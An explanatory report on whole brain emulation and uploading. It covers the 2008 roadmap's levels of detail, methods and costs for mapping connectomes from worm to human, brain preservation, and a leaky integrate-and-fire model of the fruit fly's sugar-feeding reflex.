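# Whole brain emulation and uploading: why it trails brain-inspired AI, and what a working model of a human mind would need

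## What whole brain emulation is, and how it differs from brain-inspired AI

Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in fine detail and running the result as a computer program that behaves as the original brain did, for the same internal reasons. Uploading means doing this to a particular person, in the hope that the program keeps that person's memories and character. Nobody has yet emulated or uploaded a human being. The closest attempts are programs built on the wiring of a worm's or a fly's nervous system, which reproduce a few of the animal's behaviours. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on whole brain emulation.

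Much of the technical writing on whole brain emulation goes back to Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of a two-day workshop held by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in May 2007. People want emulations for different reasons. Neuroscientists want to repeat experiments on the same brain, clinicians want to test treatments on one, and some people hope to survive as emulations. Others expect that AI with the architecture of a human brain would be easier to align with human values. This last reason makes it useful to compare emulation with other ways of building a machine that thinks like a person, including AI that borrows from the brain without copying any particular person's.

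### Neurons, synapses and brain sizes

A neuron is a cell that receives signals through its branches from other cells, combines them, and passes a signal on. In most animals this signal is usually a spike, a pulse of voltage about a thousandth of a second long that happens either in full or not at all. Some neurons use smooth rises and falls of voltage instead. In the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the smallest of the field's standard animals, only a few neurons seem to spike.

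A synapse is a junction where one neuron acts on another. Usually the sending neuron releases a chemical there that makes the receiving neuron more likely to spike (an excitatory synapse) or less likely (an inhibitory one). Synapses differ in strength, and a single neuron can have thousands.

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped the brain of a female fruit fly and found 139,255 neurons with 54.5 million synapses between them. Such a map is made from dead tissue and does not record activity. Wiring is also only part of a brain's physical state. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, also include ion concentrations, the density of receptors and the pattern of phosphate tags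 on proteins.

Plasticity is change in synapses and neurons caused by activity, and it is the basis of learning. Some changes fade within seconds and others last for years, as when connections grow or disappear. A neuromodulator is a chemical, such as dopamine, that changes how whole groups of neurons respond to their inputs. Neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that act over seconds to hours, can also act as neuromodulators, and even the worm's genome encodes more than 300 of them.

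| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*), adult | 302 | 0.002 (whole body) |
| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | 0.04 |
| Zebrafish larva, about a week old | 100,000 to 140,000 | 0.08 |
| Mouse, adult | 50 to 70 million | 420 to 460 |
| Human, adult | about 86 billion | 1 to 1.5 million |

Only the worm's figure is firm. For the zebrafish larva, Zanichelli and colleagues use about 100,000, while Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, a project to map the brain of one six-day-old fish, gives about 140,000. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (Petkova, Herrera and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 180,000 cell bodies in a seven-day-old larva, though its images also include part of the spinal cord. The usual mouse figure of 70 million comes from one strain; another has 50.5 million, according to *The Absolute Number of Oligodendrocytes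 in the Adult Mouse Brain*.

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from the brains of four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that such a small sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion, and that a later count of five women's brains places it between 61 and 73 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group made the later count, defends the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). The dispute matters little for emulation because the differences between species are much larger. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) reports that the number of neurons grows by a factor of about 500 from worm to fly, another 500 from fly to mouse, and 1,200 from mouse to human.

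### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that a team could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. The team would need a database of the brain's parts, including the shape of each neuron and the place, size and type of each synapse. It would also need the update rules, which determine how each part changes from moment to moment in response to its neighbours. The team would then reproduce this arrangement in software and run it. If rhythmic firing across the brain helps to bind an object's features into one perception, for example, the programmers would not have to know this, since a correct model of the neurons would produce the rhythm anyway.

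*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares a scan of a particular brain to the weights of an artificial neural network, which are the numbers set by training. Weights do nothing without code that defines what each unit does with its inputs, and nobody wrote that code down for the brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom think that emulating a brain does not require a full account of how intelligence or consciousness arises from its parts. They accept that researchers need some theory of function to decide which data are worth collecting and to test whether a model works.

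The plan also depends on scale separation, which means that a system's large-scale behaviour does not depend on the details of what happens at much smaller scales. An engineer can reproduce a computer's logic, for example, while ignoring the individual electrons in its circuits. Turbulent fluid lacks this separation because small eddies keep feeding into large ones. If the brain is like the computer at some level between atoms and whole regions, a model at that level can leave out everything finer. If it is like the fluid at every level, emulation is infeasible. Stimulating a single neuron can sway an animal's decision about what it has sensed, which is some reason for caution, though it does not settle whether single molecules matter too.

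The roadmap uses a scale of eleven levels, adapted from one that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at the workshop, to discuss where the cut-off might lie. From level 4 on, each level includes the contents of the one before.

| Level | What the model contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | Functional modules, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Neurons or groups of neurons, by their average activity |
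| 4 | Spiking neurons, with changing synaptic states |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity |
| 8 | The states of protein complexes |
| 9 | The position of those complexes inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

More detailed models require less understanding of brain function but more scanning and computing power. A model at level 1 or 2 would need little computing power, but its builders would have to know what each brain region computes, which is most of what neuroscientists are still trying to find out. A model at level 10 would require little knowledge beyond established physics and chemistry, but it would need a scan that locates molecules and a computer that can track them all.

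In an informal poll at the workshop, participants generally placed the necessary level between 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might need elements from levels 8 or 9, even if later ones could mostly run at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what is specific to one brain, while other participants wanted at least level 5 for individual traits. Fiala also thought a full account of what neurons compute probably needed level 6 or finer.

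The poll is weak evidence, because it is almost two decades old and Sandberg and Bostrom thank only thirteen participants by name. But nobody has since measured how much detail an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues still treat this as an open question that only experiments with models of small brains can settle.

### Simulation, emulation and the minimum bar

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run software written for another by reproducing the other machine's internal operations. Sandberg and Bostrom formally distinguish emulation from simulation. If x(t) is a brain's state at time t and I is its inputs, one rule gives its next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and another gives its behaviour, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X and rules F and G. The model simulates the brain if, from a matching start and with the same inputs, its outputs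 stay within some tolerance of the brain's. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f when each model state is paired with exactly one brain state.

Zanichelli and colleagues adopt this distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it will probably invent something plausible, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation would remember as much of the event as the writer did.

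People use these terms more loosely than the definitions allow. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, Max Schons, who led the 2025 project, calls large language models brain simulators "in a sense". Yet in *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons says they are not brain simulators because their architecture differs from the brain's. Under the formal definition, a simulation only has to match the brain's outputs, whatever its architecture.

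Chaos makes the strict definition hard to meet. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until two copies diverge, and a network of just three neurons can be chaotic. If a brain is chaotic, no model could track it for long. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that brains work despite their noise, so a model whose errors are smaller than that noise should be good enough. Such an emulation would do things the person might well have done, but it would not predict what the person actually does on a given day.

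How much of a brain must a model contain before the word applies at all? Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website of their report, set five conditions for a "minimal brain emulation":

- It covers approximately all of the brain's neurons.
- Its connections follow an accurate connectome, at the level of synapses.
- It includes a diversity of cell types.
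- Its neurons are at least point neurons. A point neuron has no shape, only a single voltage that rises with input and resets when the neuron fires.
- It operates on the timescale of spikes, which means milliseconds.

The last condition fits the worm awkwardly, given how few of its neurons spike.

The list includes neither learning nor neuromodulation. A program with every synapse frozen at its scanned strength could therefore qualify, although it could not form lasting memories by changing its wiring. The 2008 roadmap is stricter. On its separate scale of success, a "species generic" emulation must show the full human range of behaviour and capacity to learn, and an "individual" emulation must also keep most of one particular brain's memories and skills. The two standards are not strictly comparable, because the roadmap's describes what an emulation does and the newer one describes what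 goes into it. Schons also goes beyond the minimum, saying that a viable emulation would include plasticity, hormones and other modulatory systems, and some non-neuronal cells.

Meeting this standard also does not show how faithful the model is. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness separately, and researchers measure it by comparing the model's predictions with recordings from the animal.

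The PDF edition defines "whole brain" as at least 90 percent of the neurons. The website gives the current, stricter definition, which requires at least 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. In a human brain, the higher neuron threshold adds about four billion neurons. The volume requirement excludes models that omit a large region containing few neurons.

### Three routes to human-like AI

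De novo AI is AI that people design or train without copying the brain in detail. Today's large language models are de novo AI, even though their artificial neural networks developed from simplified models of neurons. Schons compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping.

Neuromorphic AI takes some of its working principles from the brain but does not copy any particular person's brain. One example would be a system that learned from ordinary training data by the same rules as the human cortex. An entry on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, defines the category more narrowly, as AI with most of its functionality copied from the human brain, whose builders need to understand the copied parts only well enough to run them. The entry ranks neuromorphic AI as less safe than either emulation or de novo AI, on the grounds that it lacks both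 an emulation's close copy of human values and the theoretical guarantees that a cleaner de novo design might allow. Under the broader definition, the category has no sharp boundary, and a language model with one mechanism borrowed from the brain is a borderline case.

Neuromorphic chips are hardware whose circuits behave somewhat like neurons and synapses. They are distinct from brain-inspired AI, since engineers could run a conventional AI program on such a chip and can run brain-like AI on ordinary processors. *Duplicating the Brain* describes one promising component, the memristor, whose conductivity changes with the current flowing through it, so it can act as a synapse that learns. The paper also puts the size of SpiNNaker2, a large system under construction, at up to 10 million hardware "neurons". Sandberg and Bostrom treat special hardware as a possible way to make emulation faster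 or more efficient, but one the project may not need.

Emulation, the remaining route, copies an actual brain. It needs both the update rules and a scan of nearly every neuron and synapse. Neuromorphic AI can use a few of the rules without a scan, and de novo AI needs neither. Work towards emulation is therefore likely to produce results that neuromorphic AI can use. The 2008 roadmap includes partial emulations as a milestone, such as a working copy of a retina or of one circuit in the visual cortex, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected engineers to use partial results in pattern recognition and AI. They also named AI as a technology that might overtake emulation.

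## Mapping a brain's wiring

To copy a brain's wiring, a team has to find every synapse and trace the fibres on both sides of it back to their cells. Zanichelli and colleagues put the width of a synapse at 200 to 800 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), the gap between its two cells at 20 to 30 nanometres, and the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, at about 50 nanometres across. Researchers therefore usually aim for voxels, the three-dimensional pixels of a scan, of 10 to 20 nanometres.

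Axons are also long, and some run from the top of the brain to the lower spine. If each slice is 20 nanometres thick, a millimetre of axon appears in 50,000 images. A tracing error in any of them can attach everything beyond that point to the wrong cell.

### From tissue to wiring diagram

Mapping begins with preservation, because brain tissue breaks down soon after its blood supply stops. Researchers usually anaesthetise the animal and pump a fixative through its blood vessels, which kills it and locks its proteins in place. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, spent two minutes flushing the blood out of mice and six pumping in a formaldehyde solution, then left the brains in the same solution for another 8 to 12 hours. Fixation alters the tissue slightly because it does not preserve the exact shape of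 the space between cells.

To image tissue with an electron microscope, technicians stain it with osmium or another heavy metal, which makes cell membranes visible, and cut it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick. They can also image the surface of a stained block, remove a thin layer with a diamond knife or an ion beam, and image the new surface. For expansion microscopy, they cut much thicker slices and embed them in a gel that swells in water.

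Software then aligns the images so that each fibre continues from one to the next. Misalignment is a major cause of later errors, though the best recent programs leave as few as 0.06 percent of image pairs misaligned. Next, a segmentation algorithm groups the voxels that belong to the same cell. One widely used type, the flood-filling network, starts from a point inside a neuron and spreads outward until it reaches the cell's edge. Other algorithms find the synapses.

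The automatic reconstruction always contains mistakes. It can split one neuron into several pieces (a split error) or join parts of different neurons into one (a merge error). In the last step, proofreading, people check the reconstruction and correct it.

### Electron microscopy, expansion and X-rays

Electron microscopes have produced nearly all synapse-level maps, including every complete one. They show more detail than tracing requires. The fastest ones split their beam into 91 smaller beams that scan in parallel, and record 100 to 200 million voxels per second, allowing for downtime.

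Apart from cost, the main weakness of wiring maps made with electron microscopes is their lack of chemical detail. The images show the shape of a synapse but not which receptor proteins it contains, and a model needs some of this information to set how strongly the synapse acts. Gap junctions, which connect two cells electrically, are only about 2 nanometres wide and easy to miss. Researchers can infer some of the chemistry. FlyWire, the project that mapped the female fly brain, reports an assigned main neurotransmitter for most neurons.

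Light microscopes normally cannot separate objects less than about 250 nanometres apart. Expansion microscopy gets around this limit by enlarging the tissue. Tavakoli and colleagues developed a version called LICONN, in which they cut the brain into slices 50 micrometres (0.05 millimetres) thick and anchored the proteins to a gel. They heated the slices in detergent at 95 °C for 100 minutes so that the tissue no longer held together, then let the gel swell to four times its size in each direction. A second swelling gel brought the total expansion to about 16 times in each direction, or nearly 3,700 times the original volume. After staining all the proteins, they could resolve details of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 nanometres in depth with a standard microscope.

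LICONN's largest advantage is that antibodies can mark particular proteins in the same sample. Tavakoli and colleagues used this to distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, locate one type of glutamate receptor, and find gap junctions between astrocytes, which are support cells. They also trained a neural network to predict the positions of two synaptic proteins from the structural image alone. The network detected excitatory synapses with a score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. If such predictions are as accurate in other brain regions, a team could skip some rounds of staining.

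A test of tracing accuracy used mice in which a few neurons make a green fluorescent protein. Two people who could not see the green signal followed 37 stretches of axon, 0.88 millimetres in total, and took one wrong path. They also found 259 of 289 dendritic spines, the small bumps on which most excitatory synapses sit. These results are good for a new method, but one error in less than a millimetre is too little data for a firm error rate. About one error per millimetre would also be far too many for the long axons of a human brain.

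X-rays penetrate several millimetres of tissue, so imaging with them requires far fewer cuts. Researchers have reached resolutions near 30 nanometres and imaged individual synapses, though only in small samples under special conditions. The method generally requires a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays, and researchers request more time on existing machines than is available.

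SYNAPSE, an Asian-Pacific consortium, plans to image an entire human brain with X-rays at 300 nanometres. It has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre per minute. At that speed, a single beamline would need about 2.3 years to image a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres. A 300-nanometre voxel has 27,000 times the volume of a 10-nanometre one, so the map would show where cells lie and where long fibres run, but not the synapses.

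| | Electron microscopy | Expansion (LICONN) | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | Voxels of about 4 × 4 × 33 nm in the largest human sample | Resolution of about 20 nm sideways, 50 nm in depth | Near 30 nm in small samples, 300 nm in the planned human scan |
| Speed of one instrument | 100 to 200 million voxels per second | 17 million voxels per second | 1 mm³ per minute, at 300 nm |
| Molecules | Mostly by inference from shape | Several chosen proteins per sample | Few so far |
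| Largest result showing synapses | Whole fly nervous systems, 1 mm³ of mouse or human cortex | About 0.001 mm³ of mouse cortex | Small samples |

### Reducing the work of correction

For years, proofreading has been the costliest step. The largest mouse map comes from MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a project that imaged a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Its main paper, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, reports 1,046,656 corrections up to September 2024 across about 1,500 thoroughly checked cells, or roughly 700 per cell. For the largest human sample, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, proofreading a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours.

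One way to reduce this work is to label each neuron so that its pieces are recognisable wherever they appear. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for doing this called PRISM. The researchers injected a mouse's hippocampus with viruses carrying the genes for 18 different protein tags. Each neuron took up a random selection of the viruses and produced the tags they encoded. Each tag can be present or absent, so there are 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, possible barcodes.

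The team then expanded the tissue fivefold and stained it in several rounds to show which tags each fibre contained. The tracing software can use this barcode to detect when it has joined two different neurons and to match separated fragments of the same one. Park and colleagues found that the software traced eight times farther, on average, before making an error than it did with a single fluorescent label. They could also reconnect fibres across gaps of up to hundreds of micrometres, whereas the MICrONS team had to reconstruct its volume in separate parts because some sections were lost.

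The eightfold gain applies to a sparse set of labelled neurons and is relative to light microscopy with a single label, so it does not show that PRISM beats electron microscopy. A whole-brain map needs a barcode in nearly every neuron, but one of the better viruses for delivery through the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. They also calculate that with 25 tags, about 10 million neurons in a human brain would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to, though their positions would often tell them apart. For uploading, a person would have to receive the viruses before death, because neurons can make the tags only while they are alive.

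The other approach is better tracing software. PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025, divides the images into fragments of neurons, then proposes ways to join them and rates how plausible each resulting neuron's shape is. In a test on mouse cortex, it made about a tenth as many errors in axons as the best earlier method. Its developers estimate that this would make proofreading a whole mouse brain up to 84 times faster than previous estimates assumed. Schons puts its speed at about 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour, so a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would still take 7.4 million hours.

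Software can also take over corrections that people used to make. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a system that was trained on earlier human decisions and used on the male fly map. It delivered 90 percent of the value of one kind of guided proofreading at 80 percent lower cost. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) adds more training data, with over 716,000 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps, but still describes proofreading as the step that limits the speed of the whole field.

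### Which brains have maps

| Specimen | Neurons | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | 302 | Complete, in about ten versions |
| Female fly, brain | 139,255 | Complete (2024) |
| Female fly, brain and nerve cord | about 160,000 | Complete (June 2026) |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | over 166,000 | Complete (September 2026) |
| Zebrafish larva, brain | 100,000 or more | Imaged several times, reconstruction under way |
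| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex | about 120,000 | Traced automatically, a small part proofread |
| Human, 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | about 16,000 | Traced automatically, 104 neurons proofread at release |

The first worm map, from 1986, combined images of several animals, and its makers traced the neurons by hand. Researchers have since mapped worms of both sexes and at several stages of development, as well as the complete brain of a fly larva.

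Two maps published in 2026 extend the adult fly's wiring beyond the brain to the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings much as a spinal cord does. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in *Nature* in June, presents the first of them, which academic neurobiologists, paid teams and volunteers helped to correct. That map contains around 160,000 neurons, according to Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and ‘Spinal Cord’*.

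The male fly map, by Google Research and the Janelia Research Campus, appeared in *Cell* on 3 September. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* reports over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million synaptic connections. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* gives a higher figure, perhaps because one output site on a fly neuron often contacts several cells, and people count these contacts differently. The project's paper, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, reports that 29 expert proofreaders spent about 44 person-years on the map over three years. At 2,000 hours per person-year, this is roughly half an hour per neuron.

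No one has yet finished a wiring map, or connectome, of a whole vertebrate brain. The zebrafish larva's is the closest to completion, but *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, a Portuguese-language news article from September 2026, describes it as still under construction.

The mouse sample is about 0.2 percent of a mouse brain. The human sample, which surgeons removed during an operation for epilepsy, is one cubic millimetre out of 1.2 million, or about 0.00008 percent of the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues give 0.00007 percent in their text, which is close, but 0.000001 percent in a table, which is about 80 times too small. Someone may have written the fraction, roughly one millionth, as if it were a percentage.

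### What a mouse brain would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm map cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, or about $5 million in total. Recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping a mouse brain with 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain by electron microscopy. Imaging would take 20 microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Human proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. E11 Bio (2024), the nonprofit that developed PRISM, also lists $400 million a year for two years to align and segment the images. It attributes more than 95 percent of project costs to proofreading, although proofreading's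 share of the figures above is between 86 and 95 percent.

Schons now thinks a mouse brain could be mapped in about five years for $100 million, or less than $1.50 per neuron, thanks to expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER. The largest saving is in proofreading. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading costs by PATHFINDER's factor of 84 gives $83 million to $250 million. But with Wellcome's other costs unchanged, the total would still exceed $1 billion, so the $100 million estimate also requires much cheaper imaging and segmentation.

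Cheaper imaging is plausible. LICONN covered 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours, so about 75 standard laboratory microscopes working at that speed could image a mouse brain in five years. Handling the tissue may be harder. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, point out that researchers have no reliable way to cut large brains into blocks, before or after expansion, without losing tissue at the cuts. Even the PRISM sample, at 0.01 cubic millimetres, was only one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. The $100 million figure is best treated as a target, because nobody has yet run the method at scale.

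Nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain at synaptic resolution. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that it would take twenty 91-beam electron microscopes roughly four years, running continuously. This is a projection, though people sometimes repeat it as if the scan had been done. As of 2025, projects that eventually aim to map the whole mouse brain had started, but they were working towards volumes of about 10 cubic millimetres, or about 2 percent of the brain.

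### Scaling up to a human brain

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, about 2,400 times that of a mouse brain. At LICONN's speed, one microscope would need 7.8 billion hours, or about 890,000 years, to image it. A microscope 56 times faster would need about 16,000 years, so finishing in ten years would take about 1,600 such microscopes.

Fast microscopes for expanded tissue already exist, but they often sacrifice detail for speed. The Allen Institute's ExA-SPIM can image 50 cubic centimetres of expanded tissue a day, but its voxels are at best 1,000 × 1,000 × 2,500 nanometres. Even in tissue expanded 24 times, that is about 42 × 42 × 104 nanometres in the original brain, which Collins and colleagues consider too coarse for tracing every neuron. The 56-fold gain is useful only if engineers can achieve it with much smaller voxels.

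Collins and colleagues think a lattice light-sheet microscope, which illuminates a thin plane of tissue at a time, could be fast and sharp enough. It would image a layer of gel and then dissolve that layer with ultraviolet light to reach the next. Its developers have used it on a mouse's olfactory bulb expanded twofold, but that was not enough expansion to reconstruct all the dendrites and synapses. The estimate for this microscope in the table below assumes it would work equally well at 4.5-fold expansion.

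| Method | Mouse brain (microscope-years) | Human brain (microscope-years) |
|---|---|---|
| LICONN at its published speed | about 370 | about 890,000 |
| Improved transmission electron microscope, projected speed | 140 | 333,000 |
| 91-beam electron microscope | about 80 | about 190,000 |
| LICONN with a 56-fold faster microscope | about 7 | about 16,000 |
| Lattice light-sheet with 4.5-fold expansion, hypothetical | 4.7 | about 11,400 |

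Enough lattice light-sheet microscopes to image a human brain in one year would cost about $3.4 billion, at $300,000 each. This excludes staff, buildings, tissue preparation and proofreading. It also assumes a single round of imaging, and each further round of staining for other molecules would add time. Electron microscopy would also require slicing the brain, which would take 200 automatic cutting machines more than 11 years. Collins and colleagues suggest that a human map by expansion microscopy might be feasible in 25 to 50 years, but they call this highly uncertain and recommend exploring X-ray methods before anyone invests very large sums. One of them, Huffman, works at E11 Bio, so their view of light microscopy comes partly from inside the field.

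The storage needed depends mainly on voxel size. With 18-nanometre voxels at one byte each, Collins and colleagues calculate 86 petabytes for a mouse brain and 206 exabytes for a human one (an exabyte is a thousand petabytes, or a million terabytes). Hard disks for the human data would cost about $2.3 billion at 2023 prices. Zanichelli and colleagues assume 10-nanometre voxels at two bytes each, which gives about one exabyte for a mouse and 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes for a human. The human figure is 13 to 18 percent of their estimate of the world's digital storage in 2025.

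Compression could make this manageable. One recent algorithm reduces electron microscope images to as little as 1/128 of their original size without noticeably harming segmentation, which would bring the larger human estimate down to about 16 to 22 exabytes. But compression might remove small structures inside cells that turn out to matter for emulation, so Zanichelli and colleagues expect that the first whole-brain projects will have to keep enough raw data to show these structures.

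Moving the data is a smaller problem. A one-year scan of a human brain would produce about 600 terabits per second before compression, and Google has demonstrated more than 20 times that rate inside a data centre.

### Why scanning destroys the brain

No known method can map every synapse in a living brain. Functional MRI, the main way of imaging activity across a living human brain, averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Electron microscopy can show synapses, but only in extremely thin layers of dead, stained tissue. Expansion microscopy requires fixing the tissue chemically, slicing it, and treating it with hot detergent that breaks its structure apart. X-ray imaging requires less cutting, but the radiation dose can damage the sample at high resolution, and the brain must still be fixed and removed from the skull.

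A scan therefore shows a brain at one moment, and researchers cannot return to the same synapse a week later to see how it changed. They may also be unable to take a measurement they missed the first time. Sections on tape or a silicon wafer can go back under the microscope, but an ion beam destroys the tissue layer by layer, and LICONN's heat treatment damages some of the proteins that antibodies would recognise. A team scanning a particular person would have to decide beforehand which molecules to measure, and nobody yet knows which ones are needed.

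However, a brain that could be stored intact would not have to be scanned right away. The best-known storage method is aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy described in 2015. They pumped a strong fixative through the brain's blood vessels, slowly added an antifreeze, and cooled the brain to about −135 °C, at which it turns to a glass-like solid without forming ice crystals. The Brain Preservation Foundation, a nonprofit that judges such methods by examining samples under an electron microscope, awarded prizes for a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018. McIntyre went on to co-found Nectome, a company that wants to preserve human brains so that their memories might be recovered later.

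The prizes are evidence that the wiring survives in the samples the judges examined. Nobody has traced the connectome of a whole brain preserved this way, and intact membranes do not guarantee that every relevant molecule is still there. Timing is also an obstacle for human patients, because the fixative has to reach the whole brain through blood vessels that begin to block soon after the heart stops. The procedure therefore works best if it starts at the moment of death or just before, though starting it before death would kill the patient.

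## Running a wiring diagram as a program: worm, fly, fish and mouse

Researchers turn a wiring map into a working model by adding a rule for how each neuron responds to input and choosing the numbers in that rule. They then stimulate some of the simulated neurons and record where the activity spreads. One of the simplest rules is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which treats each neuron as a single point that fires when its voltage reaches a fixed threshold and drifts back to a resting voltage when its input stops.

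### The integrate-and-fire equation

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, applied this rule to 127,400 neurons in the brain of the adult female fly. Two equations describe each neuron i:

dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V₀)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

The left-hand sides are rates of change. The neuron's voltage is vᵢ, its resting voltage is V₀, and gᵢ is the input acting on it at that moment, in millivolts. A larger T makes the voltage respond more slowly, and a larger τ makes the input last longer. When another neuron j fires, the program waits 1.8 milliseconds and then adds a weight to gᵢ:

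wⱼᵢ = (number of synapses from j to i) × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 mV

The sign is +1 if neuron j is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory.

| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | Differs for each neuron | The map |
| Number of synapses in a connection | Differs for each connection | The map |
| Excitatory or inhibitory | One sign per neuron | Software's prediction from the microscope images |
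| Resting voltage V₀, also the reset voltage | −52 mV | One value for every neuron, from earlier studies |
| Firing threshold | −45 mV | One value for every neuron, from earlier studies |
| Voltage time constant T | 20 ms | One value for every neuron, from earlier studies |
| Input time constant τ | 5 ms | One value for every neuron, from earlier studies |
| Pause after firing | 2.2 ms | One value for every neuron, from earlier studies |
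| Effect of a single synapse | 0.275 mV | One value for every synapse, chosen by Shiu and colleagues |

Suppose a resting neuron receives 200 synapses from an excitatory neuron A and 80 from an inhibitory neuron B. A spike from A adds 200 × 0.275 = 55 mV to g, and a spike from B subtracts 22 mV. In each one-millisecond step of the program, g loses a fifth of its value, and the voltage changes by a twentieth of the difference between g and the voltage's height above rest. In the first millisecond after A's spike arrives, the voltage rises by 55/20 = 2.75 mV. In the next, it rises by (44 − 2.75)/20 = 2.06 mV.

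| Time (ms) | g, A alone (mV) | Voltage, A alone (mV) | g, B arrives at 2 ms (mV) | Voltage, B arrives at 2 ms (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0 | −52.0 | 55.0 | −52.0 |
| 1 | 44.0 | −49.3 | 44.0 | −49.3 |
| 2 | 35.2 | −47.2 | 13.2 | −47.2 |
| 3 | 28.2 | −45.7 | 10.6 | −46.8 |
| 4 | Resets to 0 | −44.6, so it fires and resets | 8.4 | −46.5 |
| 5 | 0 | −52.0 | 6.8 | −46.4 |
| 6 | 0 | −52.0 | 5.4 | −46.3 |

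If only A spikes, the neuron fires after four milliseconds. If B spikes as well, the neuron's voltage peaks near −46.3 mV and it does not fire. The whole-brain model repeats this calculation for every neuron at every step.

Whether a connection excites or inhibits is less certain than how many synapses it has. Software predicted the transmitter at each synapse, and Shiu and colleagues treated a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its output sites were predicted to release GABA or glutamate. But glutamate can also excite fly neurons, and about 24 percent of the brain's neurons probably use it. When the researchers treated glutamate as excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. They also counted neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine as excitatory, although these chemicals often work as neuromodulators.

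### From sugar to the proboscis

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. Shiu and colleagues chose this reflex because the map contains the whole pathway, from the taste neurons to MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. They made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire at rates from 10 to 200 times a second. Activity spread to 45 neurons at the lowest rate and 455 at the highest, and MN9 fired faster as the sugar-sensing neurons did.

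The researchers had set the strength of a synapse so that 100 spikes a second in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive MN9 at about 80 percent of its maximum, so MN9 fires partly because of tuning. The wiring matters too. With the real weights, MN9 responded in every simulation at that rate, but after the researchers shuffled the weights among the connections, it responded in only 1 of 100.

The researchers then looked for the neurons between the sugar sensors and MN9. By stimulating cells one at a time in the model, they found 47 sugar-responsive neurons that could make MN9 fire. Silencing them showed that 14 were also needed for a normal response. Earlier experiments in living flies had found ten cell types that respond to sugar and can trigger the reflex. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar and that eight can trigger the reflex.

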